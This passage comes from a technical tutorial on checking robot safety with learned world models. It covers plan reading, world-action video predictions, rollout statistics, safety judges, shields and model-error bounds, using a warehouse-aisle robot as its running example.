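| Thinker | Learns for itself how to use a learned model for planning | All simulated branches and a summary of the search tree |
| DRC | Has no world model, but behaves as if it plans | The network's hidden states |
| IMPALA | Has no world model and shows no sign of planning | The last convolutional layer |

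DRC is the type of network from which Bush and colleagues decoded plans.

Chung and colleagues tested two kinds of prediction. For action prediction, the predictor had to get all five of the agent's next actions right to receive any credit. For event prediction, they painted a random empty square blue, which had no effect on the game, and the predictor had to predict whether the agent would stand on it within five steps. They trained each predictor on up to 50,000 recorded moves and tested it on another 10,000.

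With all 50,000 moves, giving the predictor MuZero's plan raised the accuracy of action prediction from 40% to 87%. The gain for Thinker was similar. The hidden states of DRC and IMPALA helped less with predicting actions and did not help with predicting the blue square, probably because the square never affected reward, so training did not lead the agents to represent it.

An accuracy of 87% over five steps could fall sharply over a longer task. If the aisle robot's 50 steps were ten five-step blocks, each predicted independently with 87% accuracy, the chance of predicting every action correctly would be 0.87¹⁰, or about 25%. Many prediction errors would be harmless, so this is not the chance of a correct safety verdict.

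The 87% also doesn't measure how often MuZero followed its plan. The predictor was trained on thousands of plans and the moves that followed, so it could learn when plans tend to change and correct for this. A safety officer reading a single plan has no such training and might do worse.

For the simulation condition, Chung and colleagues trained a world model, which the agents never used, alongside DRC and IMPALA. They ran each policy in this model for five steps and gave the simulated run to the predictor. Predictions of both actions and events were more accurate with these runs than they had been for MuZero and Thinker with their plans. The world model was very close to the real game, so an agent behaved almost the same way in both.

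Chung and colleagues compared the plans of MuZero and Thinker with simulations of two other agents, and some agents may be easier to predict than others. The result therefore does not prove that simulating an agent is better than reading its plan. Simulating MuZero or Thinker would have required planning at every simulated step and a model that stayed accurate for ten steps instead of five.

### When the Sokoban model was wrong

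Chung and colleagues conjectured that an agent's inner state would predict its behavior better than a simulated run would, unless the model used for the simulation was very close to the real environment. They tested this in three conditions that made an accurate model hard to learn.

In the first, they cut the number of channels in parts of the model from 128 to 32. The blue square disappeared from the smaller model's predictions, and in one example a box passed through a wall. In the second, the game ignored the agent's action a quarter of the time. The model could predict only one outcome for each action, and the character gradually faded from its predicted images. In the third, the game displayed the character up to one step away from its true position, and the character vanished from the model's predictions.

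Accuracy in predicting actions generally fell less with the plans of MuZero and Thinker than with simulations of DRC and IMPALA. Chung and colleagues suggest that a planner can still form a useful plan from wrong predicted states if the rewards and values are roughly right. A simulated policy has to react to the wrong states, which may be unlike any in its training. If so, its behaviour in the simulation stops resembling its real behaviour.

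For the blue square, plans did better in some cases and simulations in others. Knowing the agent's moves helps little if the model gets their consequences wrong, and the small model couldn't show the square at all. In the aisle, a plan from such a model might correctly predict that the robot will drive straight ahead but omit the person, and the judge would then approve the path because the person was missing from the plan.

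The good results for MuZero's plans also depended on a change to the agent. Chung and colleagues gave it Thinker's model architecture and an additional training objective that penalised differences between the predicted and real board. The objective was meant to make the model attend to everything on the board, including the blue square. Standard MuZero has no such objective, so the 87% is evidence about a planner with a readable model.

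The study covers four algorithms and one game, Sokoban. In the degraded conditions, Chung and colleagues trained only one agent of each kind. Sokoban's small boards also make it unusually easy to learn a nearly perfect simulation.

### Robots that generate a video with their actions

Many recent robot policies, known as world-action models, predict future images as well as actions. The tutorial *From World Models to World Action Models* (2026) describes two common designs. In one, a video model predicts future images, and an inverse dynamics model infers the actions that would produce the changes between them. In the other, a single model generates the video and the actions together. Some models can do both, and the one in *GreenWAM* (Sidorov, Kornilov and colleagues, 2026) can also predict the video that would result from a given sequence of robot movements.

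A clip of this kind would show what the aisle robot's camera should see as the robot approaches the shelf. Video preserves more spatial detail than latent states but is more demanding to predict (Hou, Li and colleagues, 2026, *World Model for Robot Learning*). Anyone could watch the clip and see the person's elbow, but the clip is useful only if the robot then does what it shows.

Ruan, Hsiao and colleagues (2026), in *Is the Future Compatible?*, measured exactly this. They let the robot carry out its predicted actions in a simulator and compared the predicted observation with the one that followed:

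$$c_t = \exp\left(-\alpha\, d(o_{t+\Delta}, \hat o_{t+\Delta})\right)$$

Here ô is the prediction for Δ steps ahead, o is the actual observation, d is the distance between them and α sets the scale. A score of 1 means a perfect match. They computed the distance between compressed versions of the images, which makes the score less sensitive to irrelevant pixel differences.

Ruan and colleagues tested Cosmos-Policy, which generates futures and actions jointly, on 24 kitchen tasks, and LingBot-VA, which predicts the future first, on more than 50 two-arm tasks. The predictions matched reality better in successful episodes than in failed ones. On tasks where this pattern held, a simple classifier given only the consistency score separated successes from failures with an AUC of 0.77 for Cosmos-Policy and 0.88 for LingBot-VA. AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen success gets a higher score than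 a randomly chosen failure, so guessing would give 0.5. These figures somewhat overstate how well the score works across all tasks, because they leave out the tasks where the pattern was weaker or reversed.

In some of those tasks, such as turning on a kitchen tap, the model's predictions were more accurate for failed episodes than for successful ones. The robot had stalled, and the model correctly predicted that the scene would barely change. Ruan and colleagues treat this as a weakness of using the score to identify success. It matters less for a safety check, because the judge can see from an accurate video of a stalled robot what will happen.

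The main pattern is more worrying because the videos are less accurate when the robot fails, which is when a judge most needs them to be right. The score also averages over the whole scene, so a small error in a hand's position may hardly affect it. And nobody can compute the score until the robot has acted, so an engineer can use it to decide how far to trust this kind of video in general, but not to approve the next action.

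In *EVO-WAM* (2026), vision-language models accepted a set of generated videos as showing a completed task. A simulator then replayed the actions generated with 197 of these videos, and the task failed in 63 of the replays, or about a third. In one example, the video shows a blue stapler arriving on a scale, but in the replay the stapler never leaves the table. *EVO-WAM* notes that artefacts in the simulator's physics may have caused some of the failures.

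A check that requires no execution caught many of these cases. An inverse dynamics model estimated the actions from the video alone, and a program compared them with the actions the policy had generated. The replay succeeded in 92 of 107 cases when the two agreed closely enough, and in 42 of 90 when they did not. *Seeing Through the Illusion* (2026) uses a similar comparison but stresses that such agreement shows only that the model is internally consistent. A video and its actions can match perfectly even when both are based on the wrong weight for the stapler.

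*Cosmos 3* (2026) reports "strong consistency" between predicted videos and simulated execution for its own robot policy. For the robot's wrist camera, the peak signal-to-noise ratio, a standard measure of image similarity, was 17.33 decibels. This corresponds to a typical error of about 14% of the full brightness range at each pixel. An image with this score could be missing small objects, so the consistency does not seem strong for a safety check.

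Accuracy also depends on training data. *Cosmos Policy* (2026) includes an example in which the model predicted the resulting state more accurately after additional training on the policy's own runs. An engineer should therefore check whether the model that generated a video was trained on runs of this policy, including failed ones.

A policy's actions may not depend on its predicted video, even when the video is accurate. In *What Matters in Designing World Action Models*, Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026) altered the predicted future inside two policies that use it to choose actions. Mixing it with a large amount of noise changed the actions by less than 1%. Reversing the order of the two predicted time slots changed them by about 2% on familiar tasks and by 13% to 14% when the scenes differed from training. The actions evidently depend on the order of events, but hardly on the details of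 the picture. The paper did not test what happens if a person appears in the predicted future. Still, an engineer shouldn't assume that a robot will avoid a collision because its video predicts one.

Some world-action models produce no video when they run. *Dynamic Manipulation with World-Action Models via Counterfactual Planning* (2026) lists Fast-WAM among them. The humanoid robot model in *HWAM* (2026) uses future video in training, but the policy that runs on the robot generates only states and actions. The model in *Long-WAM* (2026) begins to generate future images but stops while they are still mostly noise and never turns them into pixels. Leaving out the video saves computation but removes the part that a person could have inspected.

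World-action models usually carry out several actions before they predict again, so they follow more of each plan than a planner that searches at every step does. According to *When to Trust Imagination* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), they typically carry out a fixed number of actions, whether or not the predicted future still matches reality. In the aisle, the robot would finish its current batch of commands even if the person had already stepped into its path.

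If the aisle robot has a planner, the engineer can read its latest plan for the next few steps and use a simulated run for the rest of the crossing. The table compares the sources she could use.

| Source | What it answers | What it needs | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan from model-predictive control | Which actions look best to the planner now, and what its model predicts will follow | Access to the planner, and a decoder if its states are latent | The planner may replace it after one action |
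| Most visited branch of MuZero's search | Which sequence of actions the search favoured | Access to the search tree, and a model trained to predict visible states | A standard model can omit hazards that don't affect reward |
| Rollout of a Dreamer-type policy | What the policy would do in the model where it learned | The model from training, and a decoder for the judge | The policy may have adapted to the model's errors |
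| Rollout of a model-free policy in a separate model | What the policy would do in the predicted environment | A model that produces the same kind of input as the real sensors | Faulty predicted inputs can make the policy behave unusually |
| Video generated together with actions | What the model predicts the cameras will see during those actions | A policy that still generates the full video when it runs | The actions may not produce what the video shows |

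## Running the check: simulating, judging and deciding

Suppose the engineer decides to simulate the aisle robot's model-free policy in a separately trained world model. She can run the check as follows:

1. Choose a starting state, which includes the robot's position and load, the condition of the floor, and where people are standing.
2. Simulate a rollout of T steps, with the policy and the model taking turns. If either is random, draw each command or next state according to its probabilities.
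3. Ask the judge whether the predicted trajectory is safe.
4. Repeat steps 1 to 3 N times. If k of the runs are unsafe, the estimated probability of harm is k/N.
5. Compare this estimate, plus a margin for sampling error, with the highest risk the warehouse accepts. Then let the policy run, replace its next action, or stop the robot and ask someone.

The policy needs to see each predicted state before it chooses the next command. Recording 50 commands from one run and replaying them in all the others would take less computation, but the check could then raise false alarms or miss hazards. If the person steps back into the robot's path, the recorded commands drive the robot into the person, which is a false alarm if the real policy would have braked. The check could miss a hazard when the person only leans out from the shelf, because the recorded commands take the robot safely past but the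 real policy might swerve and hit the opposite shelf.

Replaying commands also exaggerates small errors. If the robot starts with its heading off by one degree and nothing corrects it, it ends up about 17 centimetres to one side after ten metres. A policy that observes the error would steer back. Replaying a fixed list is appropriate only for commands that the robot will carry out without using new observations, such as a batch from a world-action model.

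### What 300 safe runs show

Suppose the engineer simulates 300 independent crossings and sees no collision. If the collision probability in the model is p, the chance of N clean runs in a row is (1 − p)^N. To get an upper limit with 95% confidence, she finds the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

$$(1-p)^N = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/N} \approx \frac{3}{N}$$

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. With N = 300, the limit is about 1%, and a single collision among those runs raises it to about 1.6%. To get a limit of 1 in 10,000, she needs about 30,000 clean runs, or 1.5 million predicted steps. These figures describe collisions inside the model, and the risk in the real aisle may be much higher if the model is wrong.

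Goodall and Belardinelli (2023), in *Approximate Model-Based Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, use a more general formula. To estimate a probability to within ε, with confidence 1 − δ, they need m runs, where

$$m \ge \frac{1}{2\epsilon^2}\ln\frac{2}{\delta}$$

For a margin of one percentage point at 95% confidence, this requires about 18,400 runs. The number is much larger than 300 because the formula covers any true probability, including one half, where results vary most. If the engineer expects no collisions and wants only an upper limit, the 3/N rule needs far fewer runs.

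The runs also have to be independent. Suppose the policy and model are both deterministic, and she starts 30 runs from each of ten recorded situations. She has 300 trajectories but only ten different results, so the upper limit is 26%.

The choice of starting states also matters. If she draws them in proportion to how often they occur, she gets an average over ordinary working days. Suppose that one crossing in 500 begins with a second person behind the shelf, and that the robot always hits that person. The overall collision probability is then 0.2%, so a limit of 1% is correct. But there is a 55% chance that none of the 300 runs includes the second person, in which case she would not learn that this situation is deadly. It is better to run a separate batch for each type of situation. With ten types and 300 collision-free runs of each, 3,000 in total, she can put a 1% limit on the collision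 probability for each type.

She can also look for rare failures deliberately. Suppose the person steps back in one crossing out of 1,000. She makes this happen in all 300 runs and sees 60 collisions, which is 20%. Collisions of this kind therefore happen in about 0.001 × 0.2 of all crossings, or 1 in 5,000. With ordinary sampling, she would need 15,000 runs without any collision to show that the risk is below that figure. The estimate depends on how often people step back, which has to come from observations of the real aisle.

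An optimiser can search more aggressively by adjusting the robot's commands or the person's movements until it finds the worst trajectory it can. A collision found this way shows what can go wrong in the model, but not how often. If the search finds no collision, she can't apply the 3/N rule, because the runs are not random samples.

### A horizon that ends too early

The aisle robot comes within the one-metre limit at step 27. With a horizon of 25 steps, no run would show this violation, and running 30,000 simulations instead of 300 would only increase the engineer's mistaken confidence that the policy keeps to the limit.

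Goodall and Belardinelli illustrate a related problem with a robot that can look two squares ahead. It avoids one vat of acid, but it can't tell that a conveyor belt leads to a second vat. Once it steps onto the belt, no later action can save it. A check that runs during the crossing must therefore detect a hazard while the robot can still avoid it. If the aisle robot takes four steps to stop, the check has to look more than four steps ahead.

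Some harms appear only after the task is over. A robot that finishes by parking across a fire exit has a safe trajectory up to step 50. The engineer could extend the horizon until somebody needs the exit, but adding a rule about where the robot may stop is easier.

### Rules, learned costs, people and vision-language models

The simplest judge is a fixed rule, such as "never within one metre of a person in the next 50 steps". Temporal logic is a formal language for rules like this, with symbols for "always", "eventually" and "until". Goodall and Belardinelli use a version that includes probabilities:

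$$\mathbb{P}_{\ge 1-\Delta}\left(\Box^{\le n}\,\Psi\right)$$

Here Ψ is the condition for a single state, the box means "always" over the next n steps, and Δ is the highest acceptable chance of a violation. The condition can have several parts. In the submarine game Seaquest, for example, the agent must not get hit, run out of oxygen, or surface without a diver.

A program can apply such a rule to 30,000 trajectories and give the same answer every time. However, it has to determine whether the condition holds in each predicted state. This is easy if the model predicts positions, but if it predicts images or latent states, the program must first recognise a person in them and estimate the distance. A rule also covers only the hazards its writers thought of.

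A learned cost function avoids part of this problem. Goodall and Belardinelli train a network to predict a cost from the model's latent state, using labels that mark when the agent broke the rule. The target is zero for a safe state and a fixed positive number for a violation. They prefer this to a yes-or-no classifier because the network can spread its uncertainty about when a violation occurs over several consecutive states. The network needs examples of violations to learn from and, like a decoder, can't recover a person whom the latent state omits.

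People can recognise dangers that nobody wrote down, but they are slow. In *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback* (Rahtz, Varma and colleagues, 2022), contractors rated 700 short predicted clips in about ten hours. At that rate, 300 clips would take a little over four hours and 30,000 would take almost 430 hours. A pass-or-fail judgement would probably be quicker, since these contractors had to draw a curve showing how well the agent was doing at each moment.

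The contractors' instructions also required a neutral score for any clip too blurry to follow. That is sensible for training a reward model, but a safety check should count an unreadable clip as a failure.

A vision-language model, which takes images and text as input, could apply a written rule to far more clips than a person could. The engineer would first have to measure its accuracy on clips with known outcomes. Even an accurate model can only judge what the video shows, which was the problem with the stapler video in *EVO-WAM*.

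A judge's mistakes also affect the statistics. If it misses half of all collisions, 300 apparently clean runs give an upper limit on the collision rate of 2% instead of 1%. A judge that wrongly rejects one safe run in 1,000 will reject about 30 in a batch of 30,000, and someone has to review them before the engineer can claim a limit of 1 in 10,000.

### Showing what the robot could have done instead

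Someone who sees the aisle robot pass 0.4 metres from a person may reasonably ask why it doesn't leave more room. We can answer such questions with the contrastive explanation method of van der Waa and colleagues, which simulates the robot's policy and the alternative in the same model.

The method first has to turn the question into a policy. It does this by adding a bonus to the agent's learned values:

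$$Q_f(s,a) = Q_t(s,a) + Q_I(s,a)$$

Q_t holds the learned values. Q_I adds a bonus to the actions the person asked about, large enough to make the agent prefer them. The bonus shrinks as the simulated state gets further from the present one, so the alternative policy gradually returns to the agent's usual behaviour. Van der Waa and colleagues chose this method over forcing the actions because it shows how the agent would behave with the new preference.

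After simulating both policies, the method lists the consequences that only the learned policy has, or all the differences between the two. For the aisle, it might report that the straight path spends nine steps within one metre of the person and arrives at step 50, while the wide path stays clear and arrives at step 53. This makes the trade-off between distance from the person and arrival time obvious. But the list leaves out anything the two paths share, so if both clip a pallet at step 40, the explanation won't mention it. For a safety check, it would be better to show both complete paths with the differences marked, which fits what Narayanan and colleagues found about complete descriptions.

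The prediction for the alternative may also be less reliable, as it was for action sequences that MuZero rarely chose.

In their pilot survey, van der Waa and colleagues showed participants pairs of prepared explanations. Participants chose the explanation in each pair that better helped them understand the agent, and then said which properties had influenced them. They preferred explanations that covered the whole policy and those that gave plenty of information. Van der Waa and colleagues note that explanations of a single action may have seemed trivial because the best move was usually obvious.

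### Labelling imagined accidents

A learned judge needs examples of danger, and collecting them in the aisle would mean near misses with real people. Reddy, Dragan and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*, proposed generating the examples in a world model instead. Their method, ReQueST, has four steps:

1. Train a model of the environment on recorded behaviour.
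2. Use the model to create trajectories, and ask a person to label each transition as good, neutral or unsafe.
3. Train a group of classifiers on the labels and turn their predictions into rewards. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the person is satisfied.
4. Deploy an agent that plans in the model to maximise the learned reward.

ReQueST searches for four kinds of trajectory: those on which the classifiers disagree, those that differ from earlier examples, those with the lowest predicted rewards, and those with the highest. The low-reward search finds behaviour that the classifiers label unsafe, so that a person can check whether those labels are right. The high-reward search finds behaviour that the classifiers may wrongly reward. For the aisle robot, it might produce a fast, direct path that brushes past the person in the aisle and still receives full reward.

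Each search maximises

$$J(\tau) + \lambda \log p_\phi(\tau)$$

where J measures how useful the trajectory τ would be as a question and p_φ is its probability according to the model. A large λ keeps the trajectory realistic. A small one allows stranger situations, which may be informative but can also be impossible or hard for a person to interpret.

Reddy and colleagues tested ReQueST in a two-dimensional navigation task with a goal in one corner and a trap in the opposite one. The agent started far from the trap during training and next to it in the test. ReQueST learned to classify every unsafe state correctly, and its agent never entered the trap. The comparison methods used labels only on trajectories from the training environment, which rarely reached the trap. They learned to recognise none of the unsafe states, and their agents failed 75% of the time.

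This demonstrates well why starting states matter, but the task suited ReQueST very well. Reddy and colleagues deliberately made the training and test situations different. They also set λ to zero, so the search could place the agent anywhere on the map without finding a route there. In an image-based car racing game, however, ReQueST worked best when the trajectories had to follow the model's dynamics. The "users" in all the experiments were programs that knew the correct labels, so the results don't show whether a person could have judged the predicted images.

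ReQueST also doesn't remove all the danger from training. Reddy and colleagues trained their model on random behaviour, which may take the agent into unsafe states. They argue that one model can serve many tasks, so this risk isn't repeated for each one, and that safe demonstrations could replace the random behaviour.

Rahtz and colleagues followed both suggestions about people, using human contractors to record the behaviour and to label the predictions. Their agent had to collect three apples in a 3D arena without falling off the edge. In a second version of the task, it had to avoid touching red blocks whose positions determined its reward. Twenty contractors spent 160 hours exploring the arenas and recorded about 15,000 trajectories, and the world model learned from these to predict images.

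The contractors then spent ten hours rating 500 clips of random behaviour and 200 clips that the search had optimised for high or low reward. The finished agent sampled 128 random action sequences of 100 steps in the model, carried out the first 50 actions of the best sequence, and planned again. An episode of about 15 seconds took about 15 minutes to run this way, with 50 computers working in parallel.

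In the arena with the edge, ReQueST had 3 to 20 times fewer falls during training than a standard model-free agent, which fell more than 900 times even in its best case. All of ReQueST's training falls happened because contractors made mistakes while recording their exploration. When Rahtz and colleagues removed the recordings with unsafe states and repeated the process, the agent's safety in testing did not change significantly. The ReQueST agent collected two of the three apples on average, while the model-free agent collected all three.

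These are impressive reductions in accidents during training, but they don't show that anyone could certify the finished agent from its predicted trajectories. Rahtz and colleagues say that this should be possible in principle, but that their models' predictions did not stay coherent over a whole episode or match the environment closely enough. They also chose some of the reward model's settings by testing agents in the "real" arena, which they acknowledge would not be possible in a real-world task.

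The predicted runs were more useful for finding out why the agent had failed. In one case, the agent turned away from an apple that was in view. Rahtz and colleagues examined the runs that the planner had considered and rejected, and found one that went to the apple, but the reward model had not responded to it. An engineer could do the same with a planning robot to find out whether it never considered a safer path or considered one and scored it badly.

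The method also assumes that people can recognise danger in time. Rahtz and colleagues give the example of a robot holding a porcelain cup above a stone floor. The situation goes from safe to unsafe almost instantly, so there are hardly any intermediate states a person could label as a warning.

### Checking every action with a shield

So far, the engineer has run the check before the crossing. A shield repeats it before every action and overrides the policy when the predicted risk is too high. The classical version requires a hand-built model of everything in the environment that affects safety. He, León and Belardinelli (2021), in *Do Androids Dream of Electric Fences?*, replaced this with a learned world model and called the method latent shielding. It works as follows:

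1. The policy proposes an action, and the model predicts the next latent state.
2. The policy reacts to that state, the model predicts the next one, and so on up to the horizon. The shield can add a little noise to the policy's later actions to cover less typical behaviour.
3. A learned classifier labels each predicted state as safe or unsafe. A single unsafe state makes the whole trajectory unsafe.
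4. The shield repeats this several times. If the share of unsafe trajectories is above a threshold, it tries other actions until it finds one that appears safe. If there is none, it acts at random.

The last resort is hard to justify for the aisle robot, which should stop and ask someone instead.

In a grid world, the shield sampled 20 trajectories, looking two steps ahead, and used a threshold of 15%, so it intervened only if at least four were unsafe. An action with a 30% chance of a violation in the model would pass about one time in nine. Even 20 clean runs would be consistent with a risk of up to 14%. A shield that has to act quickly can catch likely accidents, but the engineer still needs the larger batch of runs beforehand to find the rare ones.

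He, León and Belardinelli compared it with an unshielded agent and with an older shield that used the true simulator. In the second environment, a car had to drive as close as possible to a cliff, and its controls sometimes stuck. The table gives the average number of violations per test episode.

| Environment | No shield | Latent shield | Shield with the true simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid world, fixed layout | 2.25 | 0.30 | 0 |
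| Grid world, varying layouts | 33.7 | 4.50 | 0 |
| Car, controls stick 10% of the time | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Car, controls stick 50% of the time | 0.54 | 0.18 | 0.22 |

Each figure is an average over five trained agents, and some of the standard deviations are larger than the averages. The agents with a latent shield were also penalized in training whenever the shield intervened, so the policies themselves may have become safer too. Still, a sevenfold reduction in violations in the grid worlds is substantial. The older shield had no violations there, which suggests that most of the remaining ones came from the learned parts of the system. He, León and Belardinelli say that safety in the true environment is not guaranteed and depends on the model's accuracy.

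A poor model can also make a shield too cautious. If the classifier starts by labelling everything unsafe, the agent can't explore, so the model never gets the data it needs to improve. He, León and Belardinelli therefore switched the shield on gradually, which increased the reward their agents earned during training.

Goodall and Belardinelli's approximate model-based shielding extends this approach in two ways. It predicts 15 steps, then uses a "safety critic", a network that estimates future costs, to cover steps 16 to 30. It also has a separate backup policy, trained only to avoid violations, which takes over when the check fails. The algorithm doesn't simulate the backup policy before using it, so the engineer would have to test that policy separately.

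Before each action, the shield samples 512 trajectories and requires at least 99% of them to be safe, so at most five can be unsafe. This is meant to keep the true chance of a violation in the next 30 steps at or below 10%, and the gap between 1% and 10% allows for error.

How well it does this depends heavily on the model. If the shield could sample from the true environment, 512 trajectories would put the estimate within the margin with more than 99.9% confidence. With a learned model, the corresponding theorem requires four times as many trajectories for the same confidence, so 512 give only about 75% confidence. The theorem also assumes that the model's next-state probabilities are never off by more than the margin divided by the number of steps, here 0.09/30 = 0.003.

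That is a very strict condition. Goodall and Belardinelli derive how much data would be enough to meet it in a small environment where the model is built by counting what happened. With four possible next states and a deterministic policy, their formula gives about nine million visits to each state. Fewer might be enough, but a figure this large shows that the guarantee is far from practical for a camera-based robot. For Atari games, they rely on the world model's training to reduce the error and do not verify that it is small enough.

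They tested the shield on five of these games by counting violations over ten million steps of training:

| Game | Without shield | With shield | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kung Fu Master | 427,476 | 10,936 | 97% |
| Double Dunk | 877,499 | 66,248 | 92% |
| Seaquest | 73,641 | 40,147 | 45% |
| Assault | 18,745 | 12,638 | 33% |
| Enduro | 167,933 | 132,147 | 21% |

The shielded agents' best scores were about the same or higher. But Goodall and Belardinelli ran each agent only once, so some of the smaller differences could be due to chance. In Enduro, a racing game, a standard model-free agent without a shield had only 108,000 violations. Even the best result includes more than 10,000 violations, partly because the model, the critic and the backup policy all had to be trained from scratch. *Leveraging Approximate Model-based Shielding for Probabilistic Safety Guarantees in Continuous Environments*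 (2024) extends the method beyond games with a fixed set of moves.

A shield can give a stronger guarantee if it doesn't rely on a learned model for safety. *Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning* (Jin, Krasowski and Vanneaux, 2025) assumes that the shield is given a list of every state that could follow each action, along with a fallback controller known to be safe. The shield checks whether the policy could leave the safe region within the next N steps. If so, it uses a learned model to look for the best safe alternative. An error in the learned model can therefore make the robot slow, but not unsafe. The guarantee fails if the list leaves out a state that could occur.

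In one grid world, new obstacles blocked the route that the agent had learned. A simple shield that replaced dangerous moves with "stop" kept the agent safe, but the agent never reached the goal. The agent also got stuck when the predictive shield checked only the immediate move. When the shield checked one step further, the agent found a way around.

People and other moving obstacles make this kind of guarantee restrictive. Jin and colleagues point out that an obstacle that can move one cell at a time could be in any of 25 cells after three steps, which is more than half of their grid. A shield that has to allow for every possibility would soon leave the agent nowhere to go. In the aisle, the shield might keep the robot waiting until the person leaves.

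### Testing whether the robot can go back

All of these shields need somebody to define or label what is unsafe. Pflueger and Everett (2025), in *Safety Assessment in Reinforcement Learning via Model Predictive Control*, propose checking whether an action is reversible instead. They reason that many accidents that are hard to specify, such as falling off a ledge, leave the agent unable to get back to where it was.

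Pflueger and Everett check an action proposed by the policy using model-predictive path integral control, a planning method that tries many random variations of an action sequence and favours those with the lowest cost. The method only needs to be able to query the dynamics, and doesn't require their equations or a list of hazards. They report that the check stopped the agent before every unsafe action in their experiments, while training progressed about as well as it did for a standard agent that was allowed to violate safety.

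For the aisle robot, a reversibility test would be a useful addition to the one-metre rule but a poor replacement for it. The test should reject knocking over a shelf, which is irreversible. But it could approve passing 0.4 metres from a person, because the robot can easily drive back. It could also reject harmless actions that are hard to undo, such as dropping a parcel down a delivery chute.

The result also depends on where the dynamics come from. If the engineer uses a learned model, the planner may find a route back that doesn't exist in the warehouse. The planner also tries only a limited number of action sequences, so it may miss a route that does exist, which would lead the check to stop a safe robot.

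## How a wrong model produces a wrong verdict

After 300 simulated crossings without a collision, the engineer can say that the collision probability in the model is at most about 1%. She needs a limit for the real aisle, which depends on how wrong the model can be at each step and how much those errors accumulate over 50 steps.

### How errors add up over a crossing

Total variation distance, a standard measure of error, is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event. If the person has a 0.3% chance of stepping back in the next time step and the model predicts a 0.1% chance, the distance between the real and predicted distributions is at least 0.002. Let ε be the largest such distance over all states and commands.

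Imagine the robot crossing the real aisle and the model's aisle at the same time, from the same starting state. While the two states match, the policy can give the same command in both. The two next-state distributions differ by at most ε, so we can pair their random outcomes in such a way that the next states also match with a probability of at least 1 − ε. The runs therefore stay together for all T steps with a probability of at least (1 − ε)^T. If they do, either both contain a collision or neither does. For a collision, or any other event E, this gives

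$$|P(E)-\hat P(E)| \le 1-(1-\epsilon)^T \le T\epsilon$$

where P is the probability in the aisle and P̂ is the probability in the model. Janner, Fu and colleagues (2019), in *When to Trust Your Model*, derive the simpler limit, Tε, by adding the errors one step at a time. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, derive the sharper one by tracking how much the two distributions still overlap. Simple addition ignores the fact that two runs can separate only once, so with a large ε or a long horizon it can give a margin above 100%.

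Suppose ε is 0.002. Over 50 steps, the margin for model error is 50 × 0.002 = 10 percentage points, so the limit on real collisions is about 11%, compared with 1% inside the model. The sharper formula gives a margin of 9.5 points, which is only slightly smaller. With 30,000 clean runs instead of 300, the limit inside the model falls to 0.01%, but the limit on real collisions is still about 10%. To lower the real limit to 2% with the original 300 runs, the engineer would need a model with an ε of 0.0002.

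A simple case comes very close to the sharper limit. Suppose the person in the model always stands still, while the real person has a 0.2% chance at every step of walking into the robot. The collision probability is then zero in the model but 9.5% in the aisle. Lobel and Parr use a two-state example of this kind to prove that their bound is the tightest possible without further assumptions. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) concludes that, because the analysis can't be tightened, any improvement has to come from how people train simulators.

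Most papers state this result, the simulation lemma, for total reward. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) points out that the error in total reward can grow with the square of the effective horizon, because runs that separate early can earn different rewards at every later step. The engineer only wants to know whether a collision occurs, so her margin grows only in proportion to the horizon.

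### Why a low training error is not enough

ε has to bound the model's error in every state the robot might reach. Developers usually report the average error on recorded data, which doesn't give such a bound even if they measure it as a total variation distance.

Suppose the model's error is 0.2 in the 1% of recorded steps in which the robot was within a metre of a person, and zero in the rest. The average error on the recordings is then 0.002. The aisle robot's straight path spends nine steps within a metre of the person, so the probability that the real and simulated runs separate during those steps is at most 1 − 0.8⁹, or 87%. An engineer who used the average in the formula would have allowed for 10%.

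The worst case over all states is stricter than necessary. *Reward-Free Curricula for Training Robust World Models* (2023) uses a version of the lemma that averages the error over the states the policy visits in the model. The engineer can find those states by simulating the policy. But to measure the model's error in them, she needs to know what would happen there in the real aisle, and the check is meant to avoid finding that out by experiment.

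If she has measured the model's error only on old recordings, she must also allow for the difference between the new policy and the one that collected the data. Janner and colleagues write ε_π for the largest total variation distance between the two policies' commands and ε_m for the model's error on the recordings. Their argument gives a margin of T(ε_m + 2ε_π) for the aisle. If ε_m is 0.002 and ε_π is only 0.01, the margin is 50 × 0.022 = 110%, so the simulation puts no limit on real collisions.

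Real models tend to do better than this. Janner and colleagues trained a model on data from one policy and measured its error as the policy changed. The error increased, but more slowly when the model had more training data. This should help a warehouse with years of recordings, provided that the new policy isn't very different from the old one.

### Errors that grow from step to step

Total variation is a poor measure of model error for a robot that moves almost deterministically. If the model and the true dynamics each put the robot at a single point, the total variation distance is 1 whether those points are one millimetre or ten metres apart. Measuring the error in millimetres is better for this kind of motion.

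Let δ be the largest error the model makes in a single step when it starts from the correct state. Let L be the largest factor by which one real step, including the policy's reaction, can multiply a small difference between two states. If the prediction is off by e_t at step t, the existing error can grow to L × e_t, and the model can add a fresh error of δ. Therefore

$$e_{t+1} \le L\,e_t + \delta \quad\Rightarrow\quad e_T \le \delta\,\frac{L^T-1}{L-1}$$

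if the error starts at zero. When L is exactly 1, the limit is Tδ. Lobel and Parr mention a result of this type by Asadi and colleagues.

In the aisle, L depends on the policy as well as the floor. The table shows how large an error of one millimetre per step can become.

| L | What happens to a small deviation | Largest error when passing the person (step 31) | Largest error at the far end (step 50) |
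|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | The policy steers back towards its path | 1 cm | 1 cm |
| 1 | It stays the same | 3.1 cm | 5 cm |
| 1.1 | It grows by a tenth at every step | 18 cm | 1.16 m |

A judge can use this to set a safety margin. If L is 1.1, a predicted distance of 1.1 metres from the person at step 31 is too small to guarantee the one-metre rule, because the real distance could be 0.92 metres. If L is 0.9, the same prediction is enough.

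The bound is weakest around collisions, because contact can turn a tiny difference in position into a large one within a single step, so L would have to be enormous. For example, a millimetre can determine whether a wheel rolls past a pallet or catches on it and stops. The bound can still help to show that the robot stays well away from collisions.

### Short rollouts and delayed harms

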